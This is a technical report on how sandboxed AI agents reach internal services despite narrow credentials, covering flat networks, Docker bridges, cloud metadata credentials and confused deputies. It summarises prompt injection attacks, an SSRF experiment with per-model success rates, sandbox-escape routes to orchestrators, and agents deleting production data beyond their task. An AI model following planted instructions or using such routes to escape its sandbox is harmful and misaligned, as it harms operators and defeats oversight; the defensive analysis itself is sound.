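# Network egress restriction for sandboxed AI agents: why a narrow credential does not limit what an agent can reach

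## What are an agent sandbox, a scoped credential and network egress?

Network egress restriction limits which outbound connections a program may open. Operators of AI agents combine it with a sandbox, which confines the code an agent runs, and a scoped credential, which grants access only to what the agent's task needs. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, mainly by writing code and running commands. Agents carry out long chains of steps, and Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that agents call other software and company resources along the way with limited human oversight.

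### Why agents run code in a sandbox

A coding agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a program around the model runs it, and the output returns as text that the model uses to write the next command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one such agent, Claude Code, which navigates a codebase, edits files and runs tests to check its work. These are ordinary commands that run with the permissions of the account executing them, so a test script can delete a directory or open a connection to another machine.

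One safeguard is to ask a person to approve every command. Anthropic warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" without paying much attention. A sandbox replaces most of those requests with a fixed boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox is usually a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of the files and network on a shared machine, or a virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system on simulated hardware. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, and Anthropic tells users to run the whole program inside a container or similar enclosure if they also want to confine its other tools and its connectors to outside services.

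The most ordinary reason to confine agents is that they overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks and counted the runs in which an agent did something nobody had authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds junk, project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. The three more permissive agents overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, and the one that stops to ask did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Qu and colleagues designed the tasks to separate careful behaviour from careless, so these figures do not estimate how often agents overreach in everyday work. The paper also cites real losses. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent running in the code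 editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with its backup.

Agents also read material that strangers wrote, such as web pages, bug reports and software package documentation. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in such material so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. David C argues that language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as a single stream of text and predict what comes next, whereas a database engine can keep the two apart. In David C's view, there may never be a complete fix, and designers should ask what would happen if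 an attacker had direct use of the agent's tools.

Test results so far support that advice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, some of them acting as coding agents. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could read the agent's conversation before composing an attack, which real attackers seldom can. On the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), 15% to 20% of attacked runs ended in compromise on average, depending on how compromise was judged. Newer models do much better on the older tests, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem remained unsolved even in the most robust of them.

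The model itself may also aim at something its operator did not intend. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six companies and distinguished harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request from its user, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues motives of its own. The researchers were looking for such behaviour under controlled conditions, so the simulations are poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Frequency matters less for sandbox design, because a deletion does the same damage whether it began as a misreading, a planted instruction or an unintended goal. A boundary outside the model works without anyone having to identify the cause.

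### One request, from a container to a database

Suppose an agent in a container is correcting a sales report, and its script must read a table in a company database. The script refers to the database by a name such as "sales-db.internal". Computers on a network deliver data to numerical addresses, so the container must first look up the name. It sends the name to a domain name system (DNS) server, which replies with an address such as 10.20.4.7.

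That address lies in a private range. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) lists three blocks of addresses that any organisation may use internally without asking anyone: those beginning with 10, those from 172.16 to 172.31, and those beginning with 192.168. Thousands of companies can use the same address at once, and routers on the public internet should not carry traffic to it. A private address therefore keeps the database out of direct reach from outside, but it does not restrict access from machines already inside. Under the scheme, private machines "can communicate with all other hosts inside the enterprise", and the memo states that it does not deal with security. Rekhter and colleagues also suggest that an organisation run two name servers, one for outsiders with a partial list of names and one for insiders with the full set. A container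 that can query the inside server can thus look up machines unrelated to its task.

An address identifies a machine, or more exactly one of its network connections. A machine may run many services, and each is identified by a port number. A PostgreSQL database usually listens on port 5432, while a web page for administering the same machine might use port 8080. The script's destination is therefore address 10.20.4.7, port 5432.

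Next the operating system looks for a route, a table entry that gives the next stop for traffic to a range of addresses. If no entry matches, the attempt fails because the system has nowhere to send the data. If one matches, the data may pass through one or more firewalls on the way. A firewall compares each attempted connection with a list of rules, typically about the source, destination and port, and either passes it on or blocks it. A firewall may run on the machine that hosts the container, on the database machine, or on equipment between them. If every firewall allows the connection and a program is listening on port 5432, the two sides exchange a few short messages to open it.

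The script has not yet presented a password. The database now requires a user name and some proof of identity, checks them, and looks up what that user may do. Then it runs the query or rejects it.

Many sandboxes route connections through a proxy. The container sends the proxy a request naming a destination, and if the proxy's rules allow it, the proxy opens a second connection to that destination and relays the data. Because the request includes the destination's name, the rules can refer to names as well as numerical addresses. Docker's *Policies*, the documentation for one commercial agent sandbox, describes a setup in which web traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host machine. Other connections over TCP, a common protocol that carries most database traffic, need a rule that gives the address and port. Anthropic also puts Claude Code's proxy outside the sandbox, where commands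 inside cannot rewrite its rules.

### Can the program connect, and will the service accept the request?

The database request succeeded because it met two separate conditions. First, the script could open a connection to the database, which depends on name resolution, routes, firewalls and proxies. Second, the request passed the database's own checks, which determine whether the database does what the script asks.

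A credential is a token, key, password or certificate that a service checks before it answers a request. Its scope is the set of operations and data that it permits at that service. The check has two parts, authentication and authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives definitions that are still useful: to authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorise is to grant that party access to certain information. For example, a password authenticates a script as the user "report-reader", and a table of permissions inside the database authorises that user to read only sales figures. Some services authenticate users with little authorisation, for example by giving every recognised user full control. Others do neither and answer whoever connects.

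An egress policy is a set of rules, enforced outside the agent's control, about which outbound connections a sandbox may make. Any connection that leaves the sandbox counts as egress, whether it goes to a website abroad or a database on the same rack. A program's reach is the set of services it can connect to. Operators can narrow that reach with firewall or proxy rules, or with network namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own routes and ports.

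Different parts of an organisation often control credentials and network access. The owner of a database issues its passwords, while whoever runs the network or the sandbox decides which connections to allow. A script generally needs both a connection and a valid password to use a service that checks passwords. But if a service accepts anyone who connects, network rules alone determine whether the script can use it, and giving the script a narrow password for some other service does not restrict that access.

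Tran and colleagues describe conventional access control, including keys and role-based permissions, as centred on identity, where a system recognises a party once and then applies a fixed list of permissions. They also want an agent's access to other services to be off by default, with an explicit grant for each destination. They argue that enforcement has to sit outside the agent because a model that an attacker can manipulate cannot be relied on to block its own leaks. They concede that controlling connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sharing too much information with an approved one.

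### Least privilege at both points

Narrow credentials and narrow egress policies both apply the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course on computer security. They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

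For the sales report, least privilege at the database means an account that can read one table, cannot write, and stops working when the task ends. On the network, it means a rule that lets this container connect to 10.20.4.7 on port 5432 and to whatever else the agent needs to run, such as a name server. All other connections fail. Refusing any connection that no rule permits is usually called default deny, and the list of permitted destinations is an allowlist.

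Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for default deny, which they called fail-safe defaults and said E. Glaser had suggested in 1965. Any list of rules will contain mistakes. A mistake in a list of what is allowed tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to leave something open and may go unnoticed because normal use never touches it. Docker's sandbox offers both approaches. Its "open" setting permits all outbound traffic, "balanced" denies by default but permits common development sites, and "locked down" blocks even the model provider until the user allows it.

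Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code applies the principle at both points for git, the standard tool for storing and sharing versions of code. The sandbox holds a credential that works only at Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the request, including whether the agent is writing to the branch the user chose. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token, which never enters the sandbox, and forwards the request to the code host GitHub.

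An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its operator has to set its privileges before knowing which commands will run and what access they will need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that security mechanisms generate verifiable least-privilege policies for agents, but says this still needs research. Until then, operators are likely to grant more access than a task needs, at least for credentials and destinations it might plausibly require.

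### Data leaving, and access to internal systems

Egress restriction addresses two harms. One is data leaking to the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for preventing this, so that a borrowed program can use data but cannot release them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant send secrets from a conversation to a third party. In one attack from 2025, an email that looked like routine business about a restructuring told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside page. The attack worked half the time in testing. Anthropic's stated reasons for network isolation, to prevent leaks of sensitive information and downloads of malicious software, also concern the internet.

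The other harm is access to internal systems, which can cause damage without any data leaving the organisation. For example, a script could empty a database table or change a setting through an admin interface (a page or programming interface for controlling a service). Rules that prevent one harm may not prevent the other. If an operator blocks the public internet but leaves the private address ranges open, a script cannot upload a file to an outside server, but it can still connect to the company's internal databases. If the operator blocks only the private ranges, the script cannot reach those databases but can still upload the file.

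This report is mainly about access to internal systems. It covers leaks chiefly as a possible next step, because an agent that can read an internal database could leak more data.

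## Why does a narrow credential not limit what an agent can use?

In the sales-report example, only the database that checks the password restricts the script to one read-only table. A cache or admin interface on the same network never receives that password, so the restriction does not limit what the script can do there. Some tokens contain a list of permissions, but the list has an effect only where a service reads the token and enforces it.

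An operator who wants to know what an agent can do therefore has to look beyond its credentials. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause the deployment to perform, "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach". The paper proposes a component that issues short-lived credentials and estimates this authority from the grants currently active. Such an estimate misses any service that will act without a grant. Those services are still part of the agent's effective access, meaning the set of services it can get to act for it.

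An agent that can reach a service may get access that its own credential was never meant to provide. The service may require no credential, or accept callers by their network address. Infrastructure may attach an identity to the agent's call. The service may also hand out credentials, use its own authority to act for the agent, or run software with exploitable flaws.

### Services that check nothing, or only an address

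Redis, a data store that many websites use as a cache, is designed for "trusted clients inside trusted environments". Passwords are optional, and the documentation presents them as a second layer in case a firewall fails. In the usual setup, a client can run every command, including one that deletes the whole data set. This is reasonable when only the website's own servers can connect. But a sandbox on the same network is also inside the trusted environment, even if nobody decided to trust the code it runs.

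Such caches are common. According to *RediShell*, by the cloud security company Wiz, the official Redis container requires no authentication by default, and 57% of cloud environments install Redis from a container image. Wiz also found about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet, about 60,000 of them without authentication. Those counts exclude servers on private networks, which matter more for an agent's sandbox. For private networks, the best evidence is anecdotal. InfoQ (2025) quotes Khawaja Shams, head of the caching company Momento, as saying he often sees customers run caches without authentication inside private cloud networks.

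Other services check where a request comes from. A Redis server with default settings and no password accepts commands only from its own machine, over the loopback interface (a machine's network connection to itself), and returns an error to other callers. An admin interface may be less strict and accept any private IP address. Any program running at an accepted address passes the check, whether it is the administrator's maintenance script or a script that an agent wrote a minute ago.

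### Identities and credentials from infrastructure

Equipment between the sandbox and a service can add an identity that the agent never held. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a setup in which programs in the sandbox carry placeholder keys, which a proxy replaces with real ones as it forwards each request. The agent cannot leak a key it never had, and Anthropic's git proxy has the same benefit. But the agent can still use the key for any request that the proxy lets through, so its access depends on the proxy's rules and the real key's scope. A service mesh, a layer of proxies that carries traffic between an organisation's services, can attach identities in a similar way.

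*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related gap in systems where one agent passes work to another. The last agent in the chain may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user who set the task. The tool can authenticate the call but cannot check whether that user authorised the action. One remedy the paper discusses is the macaroon, a token to which an agent can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted destination, before passing it on. Here too, the restrictions work only if the service that checks the token can interpret them.

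A metadata service can give an agent a credential in addition to its own token. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program on a rented virtual machine can look up facts about that machine at the address 169.254.169.254. If the machine's owner has assigned it a role, which is a set of permissions for other AWS services, the program can also get temporary credentials for that role there. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that no authentication protects this data and that potentially any software on the machine can view it. An agent with a narrow token may therefore be able to obtain all of the machine's permissions. A firewall rule that blocks only the three private address ranges does not block the metadata address, which lies outside them.

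AWS later added a second version of the service, in which a program first requests a session token and then includes it in each query. AWS introduced it to protect against weaknesses such as proxies and web applications that outsiders can trick into relaying a request. According to AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata*, the token works only on the machine that issued it and expires within six hours. But any program on the machine can request a token, so the second version does little to stop an agent that runs its own code there.

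For containers, access to the metadata service may depend on a different setting, which limits how many network hops the reply carrying the session token can travel. The default limit is one hop, though AWS's *IMDSv2* gives two as the default for machines running Amazon Linux 2023. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* notes that the step from the machine into a container counts as an extra hop, so the reply may never arrive, and suggests a limit of two for containers that need the service. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) reports tests of Amazon's container service in which a limit of one did not reliably keep containers from reaching the metadata service. For example, a container that shares its host's network interfaces adds no hop.

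### Services that lend their authority or contain flaws

A service can also misuse permissions that it has and its caller lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account, based on events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output. It also had permission to write files in a system directory, because it recorded usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that file, and let it overwrite the billing records.

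Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the staff who had installed it. When the compiler opened a file, it could not indicate which of them it was relying on. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users were entitled to write there. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and authorise its use. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks and proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

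Many internal services are in the compiler's position. A dashboard may store a database password and run queries for whoever opens the page. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a version of the same problem. A server fetches web addresses for its users, and a user supplies an address that only the server can reach. The request comes from the server's location, so it passes any check based on location. Agents' tools can have this flaw too. The main example in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) is a 2025 SSRF flaw in Markdownify, a tool server that converts web pages into simply formatted text for a language model.

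David C applies Hardy's term to the language model itself, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". A stranger's text can therefore confuse the agent, which can then confuse a service into carrying out a request with the service's own authority. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. For example, he cites a rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges.

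Software flaws can expose even a correctly configured service. RediShell, a flaw in Redis, let an attacker escape the environment where Redis runs scripts and execute code on the host. InfoQ reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. An agent that used such a flaw would gain the host's network access and any credentials stored on it. Network rules can keep an agent away from flawed services it does not need, but not from one its task requires.

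### Calculating effective access

These routes can combine. One service may give the agent a credential that another accepts, or relay the agent's requests from a machine that another trusts. An operator can work out the combined effect by tracking three sets: P, the positions in the network from which the agent can send requests; C, the credentials it can use; and S, the services it can use. At the start, P contains only the sandbox, C contains only the credential the operator issued, and S is empty. The calculation then runs as follows.

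1. Add a service to S if the network allows a connection to it from some position in P, and the service accepts either that position or a credential in C. A service that requires nothing accepts every position. An identity that infrastructure attaches to calls from a position counts as a credential for those calls.
2. For every service in S, add to C any credential it yields, and add to P any position it lends. A service lends its position if it will send requests or run code for the agent.
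3. Repeat both steps until a full pass adds nothing.

When a service acting as a confused deputy holds a password and uses it on request, an agent can use both the service's network position and its credential, even though it never sees the password.

The procedure always ends, because the sets only grow and a network has a finite number of machines, services and credentials. The order in which the operator checks the services does not change the result. Removing a network connection or narrowing the original credential can shrink the final set but cannot enlarge it. However, narrowing the credential can remove only services that the agent reached through it, directly or further along the chain.

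Security researchers automated a similar analysis long before agents ran code. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built a program that combines facts about machines, network rules and known software flaws to work out attacks that pass through several machines. Once it has those facts, the analysis takes seconds for networks of thousands of machines. On a real network with hundreds of users, it detected a policy violation, which the administrators then dealt with. For an agent's operator, running the analysis is therefore likely to be easier than collecting the facts it needs: which services exist, what each one accepts, and which credentials have been left in them.

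### One token, eight services

Suppose an agent holds a read-only token for a reporting database, and its sandbox shares a network with eight services.

| Service | What it requires | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting database | A valid token | Yes, first pass |
| 2. Package proxy, which supplies software packages | Nothing | Yes, first pass |
| 3. Cache | Nothing | Yes, first pass |
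| 4. Dashboard | Nothing | Yes, first pass |
| 5. Message queue's admin interface | An internal address | Yes, first pass |
| 6. Customer database | A password the agent lacks | No |
| 7. Metadata service | A request from the machine | Yes, first pass |
| 8. File store | A credential for the machine's role | Yes, second pass |

The first pass adds six services. The reporting database accepts the token, three services accept requests from anyone, the queue's admin interface accepts requests from the sandbox's internal address, and the metadata service answers programs on its machine. The metadata service also returns a credential that the file store accepts, so the second pass adds the file store. The third pass adds nothing, so the agent can use seven services in total, although the operator issued a token for only one.

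Narrowing the token does not help much. If the operator limits it to a single table, the agent can read less of the reporting database but can still use all seven services. If the operator withdraws the token, six remain. Changing the network or one of the services can have more effect. For example, if the metadata service's replies no longer reach the sandbox, the agent loses both that service and the file store, which leaves five of the seven.

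The count is correct only if none of the seven services reveals the customer database's password or queries that database for the agent. If someone has left the password in the file store, the third pass adds the customer database and the agent can use all eight. If the dashboard displays customer records to anyone who opens it, the agent can read them without the password. The total is also a poor measure of how much harm the agent could do. Downloading a public package is usually harmless, but the queue's admin interface might let the agent delete messages that other systems depend on.

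### An experiment with requests to internal services

The calculation gives what an agent could use, which may be more than a model would use when asked. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested what a model would use in the case of SSRF. They argue that applications built on language models reopen several classic web flaws because the model, which usually does not create the weakness itself, passes an attacker's text to a component that trusts the model's output.

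The experiment used TicketOracle, a concert-ticket site built with deliberate weaknesses. Its chatbot has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the reply. An admin interface on the same server can list users' personal details and delete accounts, but it listens only on loopback, so it accepts connections only from the server itself. The attacker has no credentials and can only chat with the chatbot or post a review. But the chatbot's tool runs on the server, so its requests reach the admin interface.

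In four scenarios, the attacker directly asked the chatbot to fetch an internal address in order to check whether a port was open, read user records, delete something, or make a change that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker hid the instruction in a review, which the chatbot read when an innocent visitor asked about the concert. The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded. Results for the direct requests come from the version of the site without protective instructions, and those for the planted review come from the version with them.

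| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review, with protective instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
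| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 280 direct attempts, 143 succeeded. Five of the seven models changed data every time the attacker asked, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt. The protective instructions listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. They stopped every direct attempt, but with the planted review, they reduced successful attacks on GPT-oss from five to none and increased those on Llama from six to ten. The review falsely announced that the list of permitted addresses had grown, and Llama may have been more likely to accept this when its instructions contained such a list.

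These figures are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so once a model had refused, its refusal remained in its context for later requests. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also did not refine their prompts against the models that resisted, which a determined attacker would do. The comparison between models is more informative because all seven had the same access to the admin interface, and only the model's behaviour determined whether the attacker could use it.

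Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that operators should treat instructions to the model as a guardrail and enforce the actual limits outside the model. They argue for default-deny egress rules because SSRF depends on the server reaching a destination it should not. If the rules block loopback, private and metadata addresses, internal names and admin services, the request fails even when the attacker has full control of the model. They did not test TicketOracle with such rules, so this part of their case rests on reasoning. The rules would also have to apply on the server itself, since requests over loopback never pass through a firewall elsewhere on the network.

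They prefer checks in the application's own code to network rules. TicketOracle, for instance, could accept only an event's identifier from the model and build the web address itself. They also want admin interfaces to require a login, though whether operators should fix the services instead of restricting the network is a separate question. The address check suits a chatbot with one narrow tool, but it would not stop an agent that writes and runs its own scripts, because those scripts can open connections without using the tool.

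## How do flat networks and shared bridges put databases and admin interfaces within reach?

In the eight-service example, the agent could use seven services largely because its sandbox shared a network with them. Operators usually create such a network unintentionally, by starting the sandbox in a cloud account, Kubernetes or Docker with default settings that connect it to whatever else is there.

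### Why internal networks are often flat

On a flat network, any machine can open a connection to any other. This makes applications easier to set up, since one may consist of a web server, a database, a cache and a monitoring page that all have to reach one another. On a closed network, someone must list every connection these programs need and revise the list whenever one of them moves, but a flat network requires no such list. There is also little pressure to close unnecessary connections later, because nobody complains about them.

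Container software moved in the same direction. Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking* explains that older container systems did not automatically connect containers on different machines, so administrators often had to link them one by one. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster, and lets them all communicate by default. Packt's *Understanding the Kubernetes networking model*, a textbook chapter, says this design makes life "considerably easier for both developers and administrators" and makes it easier to move older network applications to Kubernetes. Those applications may have been designed on the assumption that every machine on the network is friendly.

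A cloud customer typically rents a private network and divides it into subnets, which are blocks of addresses with names such as "web", "data" and "sandboxes". The network usually has routes between all its subnets, so a machine in "sandboxes" has a path to every database in "data", and only firewall rules can stop it from connecting. The default rules differ between providers, and administrators often loosen them. For example, an administrator who does not want to list every program that uses a database may write one rule admitting any address in the company's private range, which includes the sandbox's address.

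### Kubernetes: every pod can contact every other

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, groups of one or more containers that share an address. Unless someone divides the network, every pod can directly contact every other pod in the cluster, on any machine. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* confirms that a new pod may open any outbound connection and accept any inbound one. An agent sandbox running as a pod therefore starts with a network path to the databases, caches and dashboards of every team using the cluster. The agent can easily find them because Kubernetes gives services stable names that pods can look up.

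Kubernetes also lets administrators sort pods into named groups called namespaces, which are different from Linux network namespaces. Giving the agents their own Kubernetes namespace does not restrict any traffic until someone writes a network policy for it. As of version 1.36, Kubernetes has no built-in way to apply one default policy to all namespaces, so each new one starts open. A policy can also fail silently, because the plugin that runs the cluster's network has to enforce it and some simpler plugins do not. Kubernetes still accepts the policy in that case, but it has no effect.

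Services inside a cluster often lack a login because their owners regard them as private. Making a service available outside the cluster takes an extra step, so a dashboard that was never exposed this way is hidden from the internet, but every pod in the cluster can still reach it.

### Docker: containers on one bridge

Docker can connect containers on the same machine, called the host, through a virtual switch called a bridge. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on the same bridge have unrestricted access to each other by default, while Docker blocks connections from other bridges and from outside the host. A container joins the default bridge if the person starting it does not name a network, so a sandbox may share a bridge with a colleague's test database or a forgotten admin page. Docker calls this a risk because "unrelated stacks/services/containers are then able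 to communicate", and advises against using the default bridge in production. Containers on the default bridge cannot look each other up by name, but they can still connect by IP address.

Docker Compose, a tool that starts all of an application's containers from one file, makes a separate bridge for each project. This keeps projects apart but connects the containers within each one. Docker's *Networking in Compose* gives the example of a file with two entries, a web application called "web" and a PostgreSQL database called "db". If a developer adds a third entry, a sandbox for an agent that is to test the web application, the sandbox joins the same bridge and the agent can reach the database too.

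1. The file does not mention networks, so Compose creates one and attaches all three containers to it.
2. Compose registers each container's name with an internal DNS server. A script in the sandbox can look up "db" and receive the database's address.
3. That address belongs to the sandbox's own network, so the connection goes straight across the bridge.
4. The database accepts the connection on port 5432, because containers on such a network can use all of each other's ports.
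5. Only the database's own login now stands between the script and the data.

No line in the Compose file gives the agent access to the database, and the developer may have thought only about the web application. The database login may also be weak protection, because a coding agent often works in the project folder, where the Compose file or a nearby settings file may contain the development password. A cache built from the official Redis image requires no login by default.

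Publishing a container's port makes it available through the host, for example so that a developer can open the database from a program on the same laptop. Leaving a port unpublished keeps other networks out, but containers on the same bridge can still connect to it. Publishing it may admit more callers than the developer intended, because Docker by default offers a published port on all of the host's addresses, and containers on other bridges can connect to it. In the Compose example, the database's port is published on the host as 8001, so a sandbox on a separate bridge could still have a path to that database.

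Compose can also divide a project into several networks. In one of Docker's examples, a proxy and a database share no network, and only the application between them belongs to both networks. A sandbox in the proxy's place could not connect to the database directly, but it might still get data through the application. A container on two networks can reach both. In another Docker example, a worker joins a closed network to use a cache but keeps its internet access because it also belongs to an ordinary network. An operator who checks only the closed network would miss the worker's internet access.

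### Services on the host

A bridge also connects containers to the host itself. The host has an address on each ordinary bridge, called the gateway, and containers send traffic for the outside world through it. Containers can also use that address to reach any program that listens on all the host's addresses, unless a firewall blocks the connection. They cannot reach a program that listens only on loopback this way. A developer might run a database listening on all addresses so that it is easy to use from several places, and set no password because the laptop is behind an office firewall.

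Docker's "internal" network setting removes the route to other networks and drops traffic to and from them. But Docker notes that containers can still communicate with the gateway address, and so with suitably configured services on the host. The setting can therefore stop a script from uploading a file to the internet but still let it reach a database on the host. Kubernetes has a similar gap, because its network policies always allow traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on.

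A flaw in Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, shows how much damage a service in this position can do. The Docker Engine creates and controls containers, so its programming interface is an admin interface for the sandbox itself. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9074 (GCVE-0-2025-9074)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that containers could use this interface over Docker's internal network without authenticating, whether or not the user had chosen to expose it. A malicious container could start further containers and might gain access to the user's files, even with an optional protection called Enhanced Container Isolation turned on. Docker fixed the flaw on 20 August 2025.

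The other flaw was in Docker Model Runner, which runs AI models on the user's machine. Docker Desktop has enabled it by default since version 4.46.0. *CVE-2026-28400 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that any default container could contact Model Runner without authentication and change how it ran. This let a caller overwrite files, including the virtual disk where Docker Desktop keeps its data. Docker fixed the flaw in February 2026, and in April it fixed two more Model Runner flaws that let a container run code on the host.

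These flaws show that a sandbox's reach can grow without any decision by its operator. An update could give someone who had never used Model Runner a new unauthenticated service that every default container could reach. Up-to-date installations have none of these flaws, so they don't show that containers can generally take over their hosts.

By contrast, an earlier experimental version of Docker's product for AI agents, described in Docker's *Network policies*, allowed internet access by default but blocked private addresses, loopback and the range that contains cloud metadata services. To let the agent use a service on the host's loopback, the user had to explicitly allow its port. The agent could still browse the web and download packages, but it could not reach nearby databases and admin pages unless the user allowed them.

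### Containers that share a loopback interface

A service that listens only on loopback still needs a password if a container shares the loopback interface, because code in the container can connect to it. Developers may see no need for one, since only programs already running on the same machine can connect.

A Docker container normally has its own network namespace, with its own address and loopback, but in host network mode it uses the host's. Docker's *Host network driver* explains that a program in such a container has no more network isolation than one running directly on the host. Its files and processes remain separate, so the sandbox can look intact while a script inside it connects to the host's debugging tools, local databases and control interfaces. Redis's safeguard, which accepts passwordless commands only from its own machine, does not stop the script because the commands arrive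 over loopback.

Docker suggests host mode for better performance and for programs that need many ports. Network monitors use it too, because a container in this mode can observe all of the host's traffic and connect to all of its ports. Docker recommends host mode only when it is "genuinely required", and few coding tasks would require it.

Kubernetes offers the same arrangement, which can also defeat a network policy there. The pod uses its machine's address, and in the most common implementation the network plugin cannot distinguish the pod's traffic from the machine's own, so it skips the pod when matching policies to pods. An operator could write a strict policy for the sandbox, see it listed in the cluster and still have an agent that the policy does not restrict.

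Containers in a pod also share a loopback interface, even when the pod does not use the host's network. Red Hat's *Kubernetes network stack fundamentals* describes a typical reason to put containers in the same pod, which is to run a helper container, called a sidecar, that handles some of the main program's networking. A pod might pair an agent's sandbox with a sidecar that collects logs or adds real credentials to outgoing requests. If the sidecar has an admin page on loopback, the page may have no login because its designers expected only the main program and an administrator to use it. In this pod, the main program runs whatever code the agent writes, so that code can reach the page too. Kubernetes policies cannot block loopback traffic, so the simplest way to separate the sandbox from the sidecar is to put them in different pods.

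### A study of agents that could contact their own orchestrator

Many agent systems have two parts. A worker runs commands, usually in a container, and an orchestrator runs the loop around the model, stores the keys and selects what to send the worker. The orchestrator has more authority than the worker, so the sandbox provides little protection if code in the worker can send the orchestrator commands.

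*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined this boundary in 12 popular open-source systems that automate penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers acted as a hostile target that tries to take over the tester's machine. They used each system's default configuration but switched on every optional sandbox and guardrail, replaced default passwords and assumed that operators reset the worker after each job. Nine systems ran their workers in containers, and three had no sandbox.

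Pasquini and colleagues first tested whether a target could get its own code to run in the worker. They reproduced ten of the systems in a test bed and tried them with six leading models. The agent executed a planted program in 97.8% of 180 runs, and in the rest the model refused to start the penetration test. The researchers conclude that designers should assume the worker is hostile and concentrate on what it can do next.

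RedAmon, one of the 12 systems, put its worker on the same Docker bridge as its main agent service and a reconnaissance orchestrator. The orchestrator's interface required no authentication, and its rule about which web pages could call it from a browser did not restrict ordinary programs. Code in the worker could therefore make the orchestrator start a new container on the host's network, with access to every service on the host's loopback. RedAmon also gave the worker an internal key that a program on the bridge could use to read every user's stored sessions, including any passwords they had typed into the chat.

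In AIRecon, the orchestrator ran directly on the host, and the worker used host network mode. The orchestrator's interface required no login. It listened only on loopback, which would have been a reasonable precaution against other machines, but the worker shared the host's loopback and could reach it. Because one of the orchestrator's tools ran code on the host instead of in the sandbox, access to the interface amounted to control of the host.

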